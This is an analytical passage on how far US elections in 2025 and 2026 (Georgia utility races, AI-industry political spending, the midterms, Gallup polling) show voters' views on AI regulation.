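In November 2025, two Democrats in Georgia defeated Republican members of the commission that regulates the state's electric utilities. Each won more than 60 percent of the vote in a state that Trump had carried a year earlier. Rising electricity bills dominated the campaign, and the power needs of new data centers were part of the debate. But bills had risen for other reasons too, including the cost of a nuclear plant, and turnout was much lower than in a presidential election. The result shows that voters will punish officials over electricity prices, but it is weak evidence of what they think about frontier models.

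Companies and their critics prepared to spend heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favored light national rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These sums show how much the companies cared about the result, but they are poor evidence of voters' priorities, since political groups often advertise on whatever subject they think will sway voters, even when their donors want something else.

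The Democratic victory in November 2026 does not prove that AI decided many votes either. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also weighing other major issues, including a war with Iran. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat after calling for an agency to police AI companies, but the effect of that promise cannot be separated from the rest of his campaign by looking at one race. Better evidence would come from asking voters, before giving them any list of issues, what decided their vote, or from comparing similar districts where candidates did and did not campaign on AI.

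Voters divide much less by party than their leaders do over whether AI needs rules. The nine-point difference in the Gallup poll is small for American politics, and nearly four in five Republicans preferred rules to faster development while their party's leaders in Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI. That agreement could weaken as voters hear more from those leaders. It might also weaken once a bill names the agency in charge, since the parties' voters disagree about how far to trust the government.
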